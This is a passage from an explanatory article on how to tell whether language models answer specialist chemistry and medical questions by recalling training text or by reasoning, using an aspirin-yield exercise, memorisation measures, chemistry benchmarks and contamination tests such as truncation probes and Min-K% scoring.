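# Reasoning and recall in language models' answers to expert technical questions

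## What recall and reasoning are, and why a right answer does not tell them apart

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Chemists, doctors and mathematicians now ask such models specialist questions and often get correct answers. A model can reach a correct answer by recall, in which it retrieves text, facts or worked solutions stored during training, or by reasoning, in which it combines facts and steps in a way that depends on the details of the question. Both can produce the same answer, just as a student who memorized last year's answer sheet and a student who can solve the problems will hand in the same work if the examiner reuses last year's problems. Some products also let the model search the web or run code while it answers, so testing what the model itself can do requires switching those tools off.

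### Training, weights and reasoning traces

*SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what models retain from their training data, divides training into three stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of web pages, books and other text, and the model learns to predict each next token from the text before it. Each round of this adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, which run into the billions in a large model. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with suitable responses. Finally, in reinforcement learning, they use ratings of the model's answers to guide further adjustments. Only the weights remain after training, so whatever the model has retained about aspirin must be in them in some form, although they contain no library of documents to look things up in.

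A model can answer at once, or it can first write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Many current models have a reasoning mode in which they write a long trace before answering. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* why writing a trace helps. A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is, so a problem that needs many dependent steps may not fit within that computation. If the model writes down partial results, it can use them to compute later tokens, and the chain of steps can grow as long as the problem requires. A trace is useful evidence about how an answer arose only if it is faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the answer. A model could also retrieve a final figure from its weights and still write out a derivation before giving it.

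### Two ways to write a molecule

Chemists can write the same molecule in several exact ways, which is useful for testing models. One is SMILES, the Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System, which Weininger introduced in the late 1980s in *SMILES, a Chemical Language and Information System*. It writes a molecule as a line of characters. According to a summary of its rules by the German data consortium NFDI4Chem, letters stand for atoms, "=" for a double bond, and parentheses for a branch. Single bonds usually go unwritten, and a pair of matching digits shows where a ring closes. Lower-case letters mark the atoms of an aromatic ring such as benzene.

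Aspirin in this notation is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. `CC(=O)O` is an acetyl group and the oxygen that ties it to the ring, `c1ccccc1` is the ring of six carbons, and the final `C(=O)O` is a carboxylic acid group. PubChemLite's *Aspirin* record has a different string, `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, which spells out the ring as alternating single and double bonds. The two styles describe the same molecule, as Depth-First's *Writing Aromatic SMILES* (2021) illustrates with another ring compound. Aspirin also has an IUPAC name, which chemists build from the structure by fixed rules. It is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, meaning benzoic acid with an acetyloxy group on the second carbon of the ring. A chemist would recognize all of these as the same molecule, but a model that has stored a fact alongside the word "aspirin" may not produce it in response to a SMILES string.

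### The aspirin question

A typical question in first-year chemistry is how to make aspirin from 2.00 g of salicylic acid and 5.0 mL of acetic anhydride, and how much aspirin this can produce at most.

The preparation is a standard teaching exercise. In Oklahoma State University's *Synthesis of Aspirin*, students mix the two reactants with a few drops of sulfuric acid as a catalyst, heat the flask in a boiling water bath for ten minutes, add water, cool the mixture on ice and filter off the crystals. Each molecule of salicylic acid takes up one acetyl group from one molecule of acetic anhydride, giving one molecule of aspirin and one of acetic acid. The maximum, or theoretical yield, follows in four steps:

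- Salicylic acid has a molar mass of 138.12 g/mol, so 2.00 g is 14.5 mmol.
- Acetic anhydride has a density of 1.08 g/mL, so 5.0 mL weighs 5.4 g. At 102.09 g/mol that is 53 mmol.
- The reactants combine one to one, so the salicylic acid runs out first. It is the limiting reagent.
- Aspirin has a molar mass of 180.16 g/mol, and 14.5 mmol of it weighs 2.61 g.

Students in practice get 60 to 70% of the theoretical yield, according to the teacher's notes to the Oklahoma exercise.

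This question is a flawed test of reasoning because both it and its answer are public. Moorpark College's *Chemistry M01B Laboratory Manual* sets it as a post-lab exercise with the same quantities. A tutor, Christopher M. (2023), posted a full solution online for 2.000 g and 5.00 mL, in which the anhydride would allow 9.53 g, the salicylic acid limits the yield, and the answer is 2.61 g. Other printed answers are slightly off. The Oklahoma exercise has 2.5 g, and the model report in Houston Community College's *Aspirin synthesis from salicylic acid* has 2.52 g because its writer truncated 0.0145 mol to 0.014 mol before the last multiplication. A model that answers 2.52 g may well be reproducing a page like that one, although it could also have made the same rounding error in a fresh calculation. The correct answer, 2.61 g, doesn't indicate whether the model recalled or calculated it.

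The two halves of the question also differ in whether reasoning is enough to answer them. Anyone with the molar masses can work out the yield, but not that a lab sheet specifies five drops of acid, or whether it specifies sulfuric acid and boiling water (Oklahoma) or phosphoric acid and a bath at 70 to 80 °C (Houston). All of these conditions work, so a model that names the ones on the sheet has almost certainly retrieved them, as a chemist would.

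### Two technical meanings of memorisation

Most research on what models store has examined whether a model holds a particular piece of training text, which is a narrower question than whether an answer came from recall. Two definitions have shaped that work, and they classify a textbook procedure in nearly opposite ways.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with *k* tokens of context if it directly follows some passage of *k* tokens in the training data, and the model, given that passage, continues with exactly that string. The model has to pick its most probable token at every step. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context (the example counts words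 instead of tokens for simplicity).

To measure how common this is, they took sequences from the Pile, an 825 GB public collection of text, gave the opening of each to models trained on it, and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters (weights), had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The share rose with the size of the model, the number of times a passage occurred in the data, and the length of the prompt. In a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated passages, 33% of sequences were reproduced after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. These models are tiny by 2026 standards and the percentages do not carry over to current ones, but this is still the common method.

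A model can match a training text exactly without having stored it, though. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a Pile-trained model of similar size, and its successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, which are predictable whether or not a model has stored them. "Cool the flask in an ice bath" is probably such a phrase. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) also allows for exact matches that come from filling in a predictable template. A missing match is weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a passage. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tested prompts with related or irrelevant text placed in front of them, and found that some training passages came out under every condition and others under only some.

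Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, start from a different thought: a model has memorised a document if it predicts that document well only because the document was in its training data. Their measure is a difference between two averages:

$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'),x)\big]$$

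Here *x* is the document, *A* is the training method, *S* is a random part of the data that includes *x*, and *S′* is a random part that lacks it. *M* is the share of tokens in *x* that the trained model predicts correctly. A score near zero means that training on the document made little or no difference. The estimates come from 400 small models trained on each of three collections. Each model trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. A news report of a particular event scored 0.28, while a notice about stock options, one of many built on the same template, scored 0.04.

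The low score is deliberate, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to exclude common knowledge, such as that Paris is a city in France, and find what a model had learned from a single source. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39), since removing one copy leaves the others. The usual aspirin preparation, which many colleges print in nearly the same words, would therefore tend to score high on the extraction measure and very low on the counterfactual one. A low counterfactual score for such a text is not evidence against recall.

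Hartmann and colleagues suggest removing every statement of a fact from the training data instead of a single document. If a model trained without those statements no longer gives the fact, the original model had been recalling it. If it still gives the fact, it has some way of deriving it. Carlini and colleagues point out that measures of this kind require hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is impractical for large models. Researchers who remove training text have therefore had to look for designs that need fewer runs.

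### Four degrees between recall and reasoning

Someone with a specialist question cares more about the answer than its exact wording, and a model can answer from memory without matching any document. *FictionalQA* (2025) tested whether models could answer questions about facts they had seen only in training documents, and found that models very often learn a fact without memorising, word for word, any document that contains it. The following scale has four positions and uses aspirin as the example throughout.

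At the recall end, the model repeats a passage from its weights, such as Christopher M.'s solution or something close to it, including the 2.61 g. The copy need not be exact or come from one page. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, a model can assemble a memory from many partly overlapping versions of a text.

A model can also state a stored fact in new words. For example, a model that learned in training that about 2 g of salicylic acid gives at most 2.61 g of aspirin can phrase this to suit the question. No sentence in its answer matches a source, but the model has not calculated anything.

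Further along, the model applies a stored procedure to new values. Many chemistry exercises involve converting masses to moles, finding the limiting reagent and converting back, and a model can do this for 2.00 g and 5.0 mL without any stored text about those quantities. The procedure is recalled but the result depends on the question, so this case is part recall and part reasoning. A stored procedure may also work less well under unfamiliar conditions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of that year on familiar tasks with one condition altered, such as adding two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. Across eleven tasks, the models mostly beat chance on the altered versions but did consistently worse than on the usual ones, which suggests that their procedures were partly tied to the usual conditions. Those models are now outdated,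 but any model could have the same limitation, so it is still worth checking for.

At the reasoning end, the model combines facts and steps that never appeared together in its training data. Suppose the data contained no aspirin preparation but did contain the structure of salicylic acid, the fact that acetic anhydride transfers an acetyl group to the OH groups of other compounds, and a table of atomic masses. From these a model could infer the product, calculate its molar mass, work out that the reactants combine one to one, and arrive at 2.61 g. Hartmann and colleagues give a smaller example. If training documents state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at a certain university, a model may correctly answer where A studies even though no document states it.

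So all four produce 2.61 g, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which of them a model used. Hartmann and colleagues add that a model may also have made up an answer that happened to be right, which is unlikely for a three-digit figure but quite likely for a multiple-choice question with four options. They also concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorisation and generalisation. The four positions are points on a continuum, and a single answer can draw on several of them. For example, a model might repeat the number of drops of acid from a lab sheet but calculate the yield.

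Nwadike and colleagues divide recall and reasoning into three categories. Memorisation is the near-exact retrieval of a token sequence, and it works only if the wording changes little. Comprehension involves no step-by-step search and uses factual associations between tokens that hold when someone paraphrases the question. Reasoning is a search through a series of intermediate states, in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the earlier states.

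Repeating a passage corresponds to what Nwadike and colleagues call memorisation, and stating a stored fact corresponds to what they call comprehension. Beyond that the two schemes differ, because Nwadike and colleagues classify answers by the form of the computation, while the four degrees classify them by where the parts came from. Long division is a stored procedure, but the number of rounds depends on the numbers, so it has the form of reasoning under their definition. The inference about student A joins two facts that no document had joined, but it takes a short, fixed chain of steps and is hardly a search. Calculating the aspirin yield takes the same few steps for any pair of quantities, with one comparison in the middle, so on a strict reading of their definition a model could work it out from scratch without reasoning. Their definition is the better guide to how hard a problem a model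 can handle, but the origin of the parts matters more for deciding whether an answer depended on stored text.

Their account of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, fits either scheme. They write that a model trained on three word problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth, while a model trained on ten thousand may only have to complete a familiar pattern. If the test question itself was in the data, the model may only have to reproduce the answer. So nobody can tell from reading a question whether it tests reasoning, because that depends on what the particular model trained on.

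### What each degree predicts

The degrees become distinguishable when someone asks further questions. A changed question alters the content in a way that should change the answer by a fixed rule. Starting with 5.00 g of salicylic acid and 2.0 mL of anhydride, for example, makes the anhydride run out first (21 mmol against 36) and raises the maximum to 3.81 g. A restated question changes only the form, for instance by giving the reactants as `O=C(O)c1ccccc1O` and `CC(=O)OC(C)=O`, so the answer should stay at 2.61 g. A follow-up question might be why the procedure has the student add a little water after heating (it destroys the leftover anhydride, about 38 mmol). A new question combines familiar chemistry in a way that training data are unlikely to contain. For example, what is the most aspirin that 2.00 g of a powder can give, with the same 5.0 mL of anhydride, if the powder is 80% salicylic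 acid and 20% aspirin by mass? The salicylic acid gives 2.09 g and the aspirin passes through unchanged, for a total of 2.49 g.

| How the answer arises | Changed question | Restated question | Follow-up question | New question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a passage | Old answer, 2.61 g, or nonsense | Fails once the wording no longer matches | Right only if the passage covers the point | Fails |
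| Stating a stored fact in new words | Old answer, 2.61 g | Right for a paraphrase, doubtful for SMILES | Right if training stored that fact too | Fails, or gives a related fact |
| Applying a stored procedure to new values | Right, if the procedure includes the check for the limiting reagent | Right, if the model identifies the compounds | Calculations right, reasons for the steps uncertain | Often runs the usual procedure and gets 2.61 g |
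| Combining facts and steps that never appeared together | Right | Right | Right, reasons included | Right more often than the others |

These are tendencies. A model that reasons can still make arithmetic mistakes, and a model with enough stored procedures can look the same as one that combines facts until someone asks a question that none of the procedures fits.

The difference between recall and reasoning matters most when nobody can check the answer against a textbook. Suppose a chemist has seen a model get aspirin right and now asks about a compound with little published literature. If the model was repeating text, its success with aspirin is no reason to trust it on the new compound, and there is evidence that recall is worse on thinly covered topics. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested factual recall of scholarly references across 38 models and found that it improved with model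 size and with how well the training data covered a topic. Where both were low, the models filled in a template with made-up details. The difference also determines whether a developer can remove an ability by leaving documents out of the training data. This should work if the answers depend on those documents, but it may well fail if the model can work them out from the general chemistry that remains. A model that can do this also deserves more trust on the unfamiliar compound.

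## Choosing questions that can separate recall from reasoning

A question can separate recall from reasoning only if the model could work out the answer and is unlikely to have stored it. A test writer can check both conditions beforehand by listing the facts the answer depends on, marking the ones the question supplies, and searching for a published answer. The aspirin yield question meets the first condition but fails the second, because its worked answer is online.

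### Five kinds of question

Most specialist questions in chemistry belong to one of five kinds, or mix several of them.

| Kind | Example | How recall can pass | A version where recall helps less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | What is the density of acetic anhydride? | Recall is the only route | None |
| Calculation | How much aspirin can 2.00 g of salicylic acid and 5.0 mL of acetic anhydride give? | Worked solutions are online | Unusual quantities, such as 3.37 g and 1.9 mL |
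| Reading a structure | How many carbon atoms are in `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`? | Reference works give aspirin's formula, C₉H₈O₄ | A less familiar relative, `CCCC(=O)Oc1ccc(Cl)cc1C(=O)O` |
| Predicting an outcome | How well does aspirin dissolve in water? | Databases list the value | A compound that nobody had measured when training ended |
| Planning a procedure | How would you prepare aspirin? | Lab sheets print the whole procedure | The same preparation without ice or a boiling water bath |

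Look-up questions can't test reasoning, but asking them alongside the others shows whether a model can recall a fact that a harder question needs. Questions about reading a structure need little recall beyond the rules of the notation, because a SMILES string contains everything else needed to count its atoms or trace its bonds. A program can also generate an unlimited number of new strings. The relative of aspirin in the table has 11 carbons, but a model that counted every uppercase and lowercase C in its string would get 12, because one of them belongs to the chlorine atom, Cl.

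Predictions are harder to judge, since a model can present a remembered measurement as an estimate. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) is about frontier models retrieving molecular properties down to individual digits. Two laboratories' measurements of the same compound often differ by more than the last digit or two, so a prediction that matches the published value to the second decimal place is more likely to come from retrieval than from unusually accurate reasoning.

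Planning questions usually contain the other four kinds. Planning a preparation requires quantities (calculation), boiling points (look-up), and a judgement about whether the product will crystallise (prediction). A preparation also has many acceptable answers, so a single mark for the whole plan is hard to interpret. It is better to mark the parts separately.

### What multiple choice lets through

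Suppose the aspirin question has four answer choices: 1.44 g, 2.61 g, 9.53 g and 14.5 g. The flask holds a total of 7.4 g of reactants, so the two largest answers are impossible. A model that notices this can guess between the other two with an even chance of being right, without converting anything to moles or identifying the limiting reagent. This takes some reasoning, but it is different from, and much easier than, the reasoning the examiner meant to test.

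Blind guessing is simple to allow for. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random among *m* options for the rest, its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

On four-option questions, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5% on average. If it can also rule out two wrong options on each question it doesn't know, it scores 75%, the same as a model that knows two thirds of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Removing the options and asking for the answer itself avoids this problem. Asking the same questions both ways also shows how much of a score came from the options.

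In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) make the same objection to most chemistry tests. They accept that multiple-choice questions can test general knowledge, but point out that such questions can often be answered by elimination, without direct reasoning.

GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, tries to avoid a different problem, which is that anyone can look up the answers to some questions. Experts wrote its questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search should not give the answer. According to OpenAI's announcement of a newer test, FrontierScience, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts scored 70% when GPQA came out in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Much of that rise probably reflects better models, but the questions had been public for two years, so the answers may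 have been in the training data of newer models. Testing for this requires separate contamination checks.

Some test writers therefore start from material that was never online. Peking University's SUPERChem has 500 questions from non-public examinations and the scientific literature, and 174 undergraduates answered them for comparison. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 38.5%, slightly below the 40.3% of second-year chemistry students. A private exam loses this advantage once its questions circulate.

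### How many medical questions need several steps

The best attempt to sort existing questions by whether they require reasoning or recall comes from medicine. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 32.8% of the questions in 11 widely used biomedical tests require multi-step reasoning. The rest mainly require recalling a fact, such as which gene regulates the mineralisation of dentin.

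That figure comes from a classifier, a small language model trained to sort questions into "reasoning" and "knowledge". It was trained on MedXpertQA, a medical test whose questions already carry these labels (1,861 "reasoning" and 589 "knowledge"). On 100 questions held back from training, the classifier matched the labels 81% of the time. Two medically trained annotators, working from short guidelines, matched them 79% of the time. On 100 questions from the other tests, the classifier matched the experts' judgement 85% of the time.

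So the classifier is about as good as a person, and people disagree on roughly one question in five. The 32.8% figure is a reasonable estimate of a quantity that isn't sharply defined. It also partly reflects question length. A rule based only on the number of words in a question got 72% right, because reasoning questions tend to include a long description of a patient.

A more basic problem is that the labels describe what a question requires of a doctor, which may differ from what it requires of a model. One of the paper's examples of a reasoning question describes a newborn with cyanosis (bluish skin), reduced blood flow to the lungs and a normal-sized heart, and asks for the likely diagnosis. If revision notes in the training data listed those three findings next to a diagnosis, a model would need only one step to answer. So probably fewer than a third of the questions make a given model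 reason.

All the models that Thapa and colleagues tested did worse on the reasoning questions than on the knowledge questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 77.0% of the knowledge questions and 68.9% of the reasoning questions right, DeepSeek-R1 got 75.3% and 64.3%, and GPT-4o got 73.0% and 58.5%. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. A single score for each model would have hidden this gap, and *ChemInsight* (2026) makes the same criticism of chemistry tests.

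A question doesn't necessarily test reasoning just because a model answers it better after writing a reasoning trace, since writing a trace can also help the model retrieve a fact or rule out options. In one of their smaller results, prompting Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to think step by step raised its score from 48.4% to 56.9% on knowledge questions, but only from 36.0% to 40.7% on reasoning questions.

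### Chemistry tests built to resist recall

Kevin Jablonka of Friedrich Schiller University Jena and his collaborators published ChemBench, the best-known broad test of chemistry, in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. Chemistry World reports that it has more than 2,700 questions in eight topic areas, meant to cover knowledge, reasoning and intuition. Human experts checked each question, and the team took care that the questions were hard to find online. They tested 31 models and compared the results with those of 19 specialists. The leading model, OpenAI's o1, scored twice as high as the best human. Models did poorly on safety and on analytical chemistry, which Jablonka attributes partly to trouble working out symmetry and connectivity from a SMILES string.

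Beating 19 chemists does not show that o1 reasoned better than they did, because a model can hold far more facts than a person. A sample question in the Chemistry World article asks for the oxidation number of the metal in [ZrF₇]³⁻. Seven fluorides contribute −7 and the whole ion has a charge of −3, so zirconium must be +4. But a model could also answer correctly just by recalling that zirconium is +4 in nearly all its common compounds. [MnF₆]²⁻ would be a better choice. Manganese is also +4 there, but it has several common oxidation numbers, so recalling them would not be enough to tell which one applies.

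Question format also matters. Runcie and colleagues counted 2,634 questions in the version of ChemBench they examined, and 2,441 of them (about 93%) were multiple choice. A thousand of the questions concerned preferences in medicinal chemistry. The sample of this type in Chemistry World asks which of two candidate molecules the reader would take further, so random guessing would get about half of such questions right. Runcie and colleagues also report that ChemBench barely separates models with a reasoning mode from models without one, with GPT-4o scoring 61% and o1, a reasoning model, scoring 64%.

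The team built its own test, ChemIQ, in response to these problems. Its 816 questions concern organic molecules written in SMILES and require short written answers. A program generated all of them, so the team can produce new ones whenever the old ones leak. The eight categories range from counting carbon atoms and rings to writing IUPAC names, predicting reaction products, and working out structures from NMR data (measurements of how a molecule's atoms respond to a magnetic field).

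Two of the categories leave little room for recall. One asks for the smallest number of bonds between two marked atoms. In aspirin, `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, the path from the first carbon to the carbon of the acid group looks nine bonds long if you read along the string. It is five, because the two ring atoms marked "1" are neighbours. No reference work lists this number, so a model has to follow the ring closure. The other category uses made-up data. The program attaches halogen atoms at three positions of a fixed skeleton, gives each halogen at each position a random value, and adds the values to score the molecule. The prompt gives scores for seven molecules, and the model must predict the score of an eighth. In a simpler case with two positions, if fluorine and chlorine give 200, fluorine and bromine give 230, and chlorine in both places gives 150, then chlorine and bromine must give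 180. Since the values are random, the answer can't be in any training text.

On ChemIQ, the models that wrote long reasoning traces (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) scored 50 to 57% at their highest settings, while the models that answered directly scored 3 to 7%. Better recall is unlikely to explain this gap, which is much wider than on ChemBench, because the questions require little recall and have no answer options to eliminate.

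Even a new question can have a shortcut. On the bond-counting questions, o3-mini in its high setting scored 89% when the molecules were in canonical SMILES, the standard form that software produces. When the program wrote the same molecules in a random atom order, the o3-mini models' scores dropped by about 40%. In the canonical strings, one marked atom always came first, so the position of the other often revealed the answer. Runcie and colleagues concluded that the models may partly have used rules of thumb instead of reading the whole structure. The reasoning models got 95 to 100% of the random-value questions, but these mainly test algebra, and a student who knew nothing about bromine could answer them.

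Later models have surpassed some of these results. *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a 2025 post on Blopig, the blog of Runcie's research group, reports that GPT-5 scored 70.2% overall. It made one mistake on the 108 bond-counting questions, which included random atom orders. It still scored 6% (3 of 50) on the hardest NMR questions, compared with 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. ML-JKU's *ChemSets Leaderboard* lists OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B at 65.6%.

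*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) goes further in checking how a model got its answer. It has 5,111 questions on 849 molecules, and software computes every correct answer from the molecular graph, the network of atoms and bonds. The molecules come from PubChem, a public database, so a model may have seen them before, but the questions are new. The team also chose molecules from groups that it kept out of the training set it released with the test.

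There are three types of task. Counting questions ask, for example, how many rings a molecule has. Indexing questions ask which atoms make up the rings, and almost every counting question is paired with an indexing question on the same feature of the same molecule. Generation questions ask for a molecule that meets certain conditions. The pairs are useful because a model could answer that aspirin has one ring without locating it, either because many small drug molecules have one ring or because it recalls aspirin. If it can also report that the ring consists of atoms 4 to 9, counting from 0 along the string, it has almost certainly located the ring.

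GPT-OSS 120B in its high setting scored 47.5%, the best of 38 downloadable models. It scored 46.8% on counting, 42.5% on indexing and 53.7% on generation. The leading models did only modestly worse on indexing than on counting, which Bartmann and colleagues take to mean that most of the models' correct counts came from finding the feature in the structure. The generation scores seem to reflect familiarity more, because accuracy fell sharply when the requested features rarely occur together in PubChem molecules, although the rules of chemistry are the same for rare and common combinations. There were more than 1,000 questions that every model got wrong.

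Models specialised for chemistry did badly. Ether0, for instance, scored 17.5% on generation, which overlaps with its training, but 3.2% on counting and 0.1% on indexing. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that has learned particular task types without a general ability to read structures.

ML-JKU's *MolecularIQ Leaderboard* also ranks GPT-OSS 120B first. The study covered only downloadable models, so 47.5% does not show what the strongest commercial models can do. On *MolLangBench*, a different test of structure handling, GPT-5 scored 86.2% on recognising structures and 85.5% on editing them.

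These questions all test reading structures, where software can supply the right answer. A model could do this perfectly and still be unable to predict whether a compound dissolves, reacts or works as a drug. Testing those predictions requires measurements, and most measurements available to a test writer are in published papers.

### MedChemBench: predictions drawn from published research

OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced a test of this sort, MedChemBench, in November 2026. Its 99 problems draw on 117 papers and patents and contain 761 distinct molecular structures. Most of the problems describe a past research project at a certain point: the protein the chemists wanted to affect, their aims, the compounds they had made and some of the results. The model then has to do what the chemists did next.

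One problem concerns compounds that block PRMT5, a protein studied in cancer research. The model must predict, for three related compounds, how strongly each blocks the protein in cells, how easily it crosses a barrier of cells and how fast liver enzymes break it down. Later experiments, which the model does not see, showed that one compound worked at a lower concentration, but another crossed the barrier more easily and broke down more slowly.

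OpenAI tested eleven of its own models without tools and compared them at a high reasoning setting that all eleven share.

| Model | Share of available credit |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% |

The problems are scored on four components: assembling molecular structures correctly, explaining evidence, ranking and selecting compounds, and predicting properties. GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for structures and also did well on explanation, but it earned only about half the credit for selecting compounds and for predicting numerical values. Since its overall score is 83.3%, those two weak components can account for at most about a third of the total credit. The overall score therefore mostly reflects reading structures and explaining evidence that the problem supplies.

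Some of the progress in structure reading is clear. One problem asks for a molecule built from a central piece and two attached groups, with an 18-atom ring kept intact. The prompt supplies the pieces, so a model doesn't need to recall the source paper. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, and in the answer OpenAI illustrates, it made a 15-atom ring. GPT-5.6 Luna also failed every time, once by splitting the molecule into two unconnected fragments.

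OpenAI states that it cannot rule out prior exposure to the published sources. A model that had memorized the papers' tables should be especially good at predicting measured values, but this is one of GPT-6 Astra's weakest areas, so wholesale recall of the sources is unlikely. The model may still have recalled answers to some problems. Because predictions earn partial credit for being close, half the credit could come from a few remembered values, many rough estimates, or both. Explanations are more open to recall than they look, because a paper's discussion section often contains the authors' reasons for choosing one compound over another. OpenAI adds that the results do not establish whether models can discover drugs or improve decisions in the laboratory.

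To test whether a model's score depends on having seen the results in training, we would also need to score it on results that came out after its training ended, using the same kinds of compounds and the same scoring. If the model did as well on the new results as on the old, exposure could not explain much of its score.

### Questions with no published answer

The surest way to exclude recall of an answer is to ask a question that nobody has answered. Mathematics is the most convenient source of such questions, because mathematicians keep lists of open problems and can check a proposed proof without running an experiment. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level. These problems have known answers, however, which can leak. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch introduced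 in September 2026, consists of open problems, so it has no answers to leak. It is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved problems.

A correct solution to an open problem is strong evidence that the model did something other than repeat a text. But a problem listed as open may have been solved in an old paper that the list's keeper never saw, and the model could be recalling that solution. A literature search afterwards should catch most of these cases. The model may also have applied a standard technique that nobody had tried on that problem, and applying a stored procedure to new material falls between recall and reasoning. Open problems can therefore show that a model is able to reason, but they are a poor way to measure how often it does, because a model that solves none of them may still reason well about easier problems.

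A chemist can ask a model to predict a property of a compound that nobody has made, record the prediction, and then make the compound and measure the property. This is slow and expensive, but it requires no assumptions about what was in the training data.

Testing a model's reasoning with a question that has no published answer requires a record of what people told the model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, the company behind the model Claude, said Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The question appeared to have no published answer, but a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported the same month in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group is right, the important information may have reached the model through a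 conversation, and the lack of a published paper is no evidence that Claude worked out the result. Claude could still have contributed something beyond the group's findings. To find out, someone would have to compare everything the group typed with everything the model added, then put the same question to a fresh copy of the model that had not received the findings.

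## Tracing an answer to the training text, and removing that text

A test writer who can't be sure that a question is new can try to find out whether a particular model trained on it. Anyone can look at the model's answers, and some services also report the probability the model gives to each token. The first three checks below need only answers or token probabilities. The others generally give better evidence, but they need the training data, the weights, or a second model trained without the text in question. Few people outside the company that built the model can search its training data or read its weights, and fewer still can afford to train a second model.

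### Finishing a truncated question

The easiest way to check whether a model saw a question in training is to give it the first half and see whether it supplies the rest. If the prompt is "A student heats 2.00 g of salicylic acid with" and the model continues "5.0 mL of acetic anhydride", it may have seen the exercise. Only the arbitrary details count as evidence. Any model that knows some chemistry could guess acetic anhydride, the usual partner for salicylic acid, but nothing in chemistry fixes the volume at 5.0 mL. The model could still guess a round number like 5.0, so the tester should also try the check on questions the model can't have seen. A failed check is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the exercise, because a model can know the content without being able to reproduce the wording.

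In *ChemPro*, Baranwal and Vyas (2026) used this check without such a control. ChemPro has 4,100 chemistry questions from web quizzes, Indian school textbooks and an Indian entrance examination. They ran four probes with GPT-4o and estimated that about 8% of the questions showed signs of exposure.

The method is too weak to support that figure. The truncation probe compares the model's continuation with the real ending, but has no stated cutoff for how similar the two must be. Another probe rewords a question and treats a near-identical solution as a sign of exposure, although a model that solves the problem properly would also give the same solution twice. A third probe alters the question, for instance by changing *F* = *ma* to *F* = 2*ma*, and counts a small change in the answer as understanding and a large change as memorisation. This rule seems to be backwards. The correct answer to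 the example doubles, so a model that repeats the stored answer would pass and a model that works out the new one would fail. The last probe uses new questions on the same concept and counts similar responses as suspicious, but two problems that need the same method should have similar solutions.

The real share could be much higher than 8%, since the textbooks and examination papers are public. It probably also differs between models, and Baranwal and Vyas ran the probes on only one of the 45 they tested. They argue that the hardest questions resist memorisation because they take several steps, but a model can store a published six-step solution as easily as a two-step one.

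### Likelihood tests

Someone who can see token probabilities can check how much probability the model gives to a text as a whole. The best-known method is Min-K%, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. Their idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The score therefore ignores the easy tokens and averages the log-probabilities of the hardest ones:

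$$\text{Min-K}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_k(x)|} \sum_{i \in S_k(x)} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here *S_k*(*x*) is the *k*% of tokens in the text *x* with the lowest probabilities. Shi and colleagues found that *k* = 20 worked best. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

In a ten-token sentence, the least likely 20% is two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the score is (ln 0.5 + ln 0.4)/2 = −0.80. If, in a second ten-token sentence, they are 0.05 and 0.02, the score is −3.45. A tester with a cutoff of −2 would conclude that the first sentence was in the training text and the second was not. If the other eight probabilities are the same in both sentences, averaging over all ten tokens would shrink the gap between the scores from 2.65 to 0.53.

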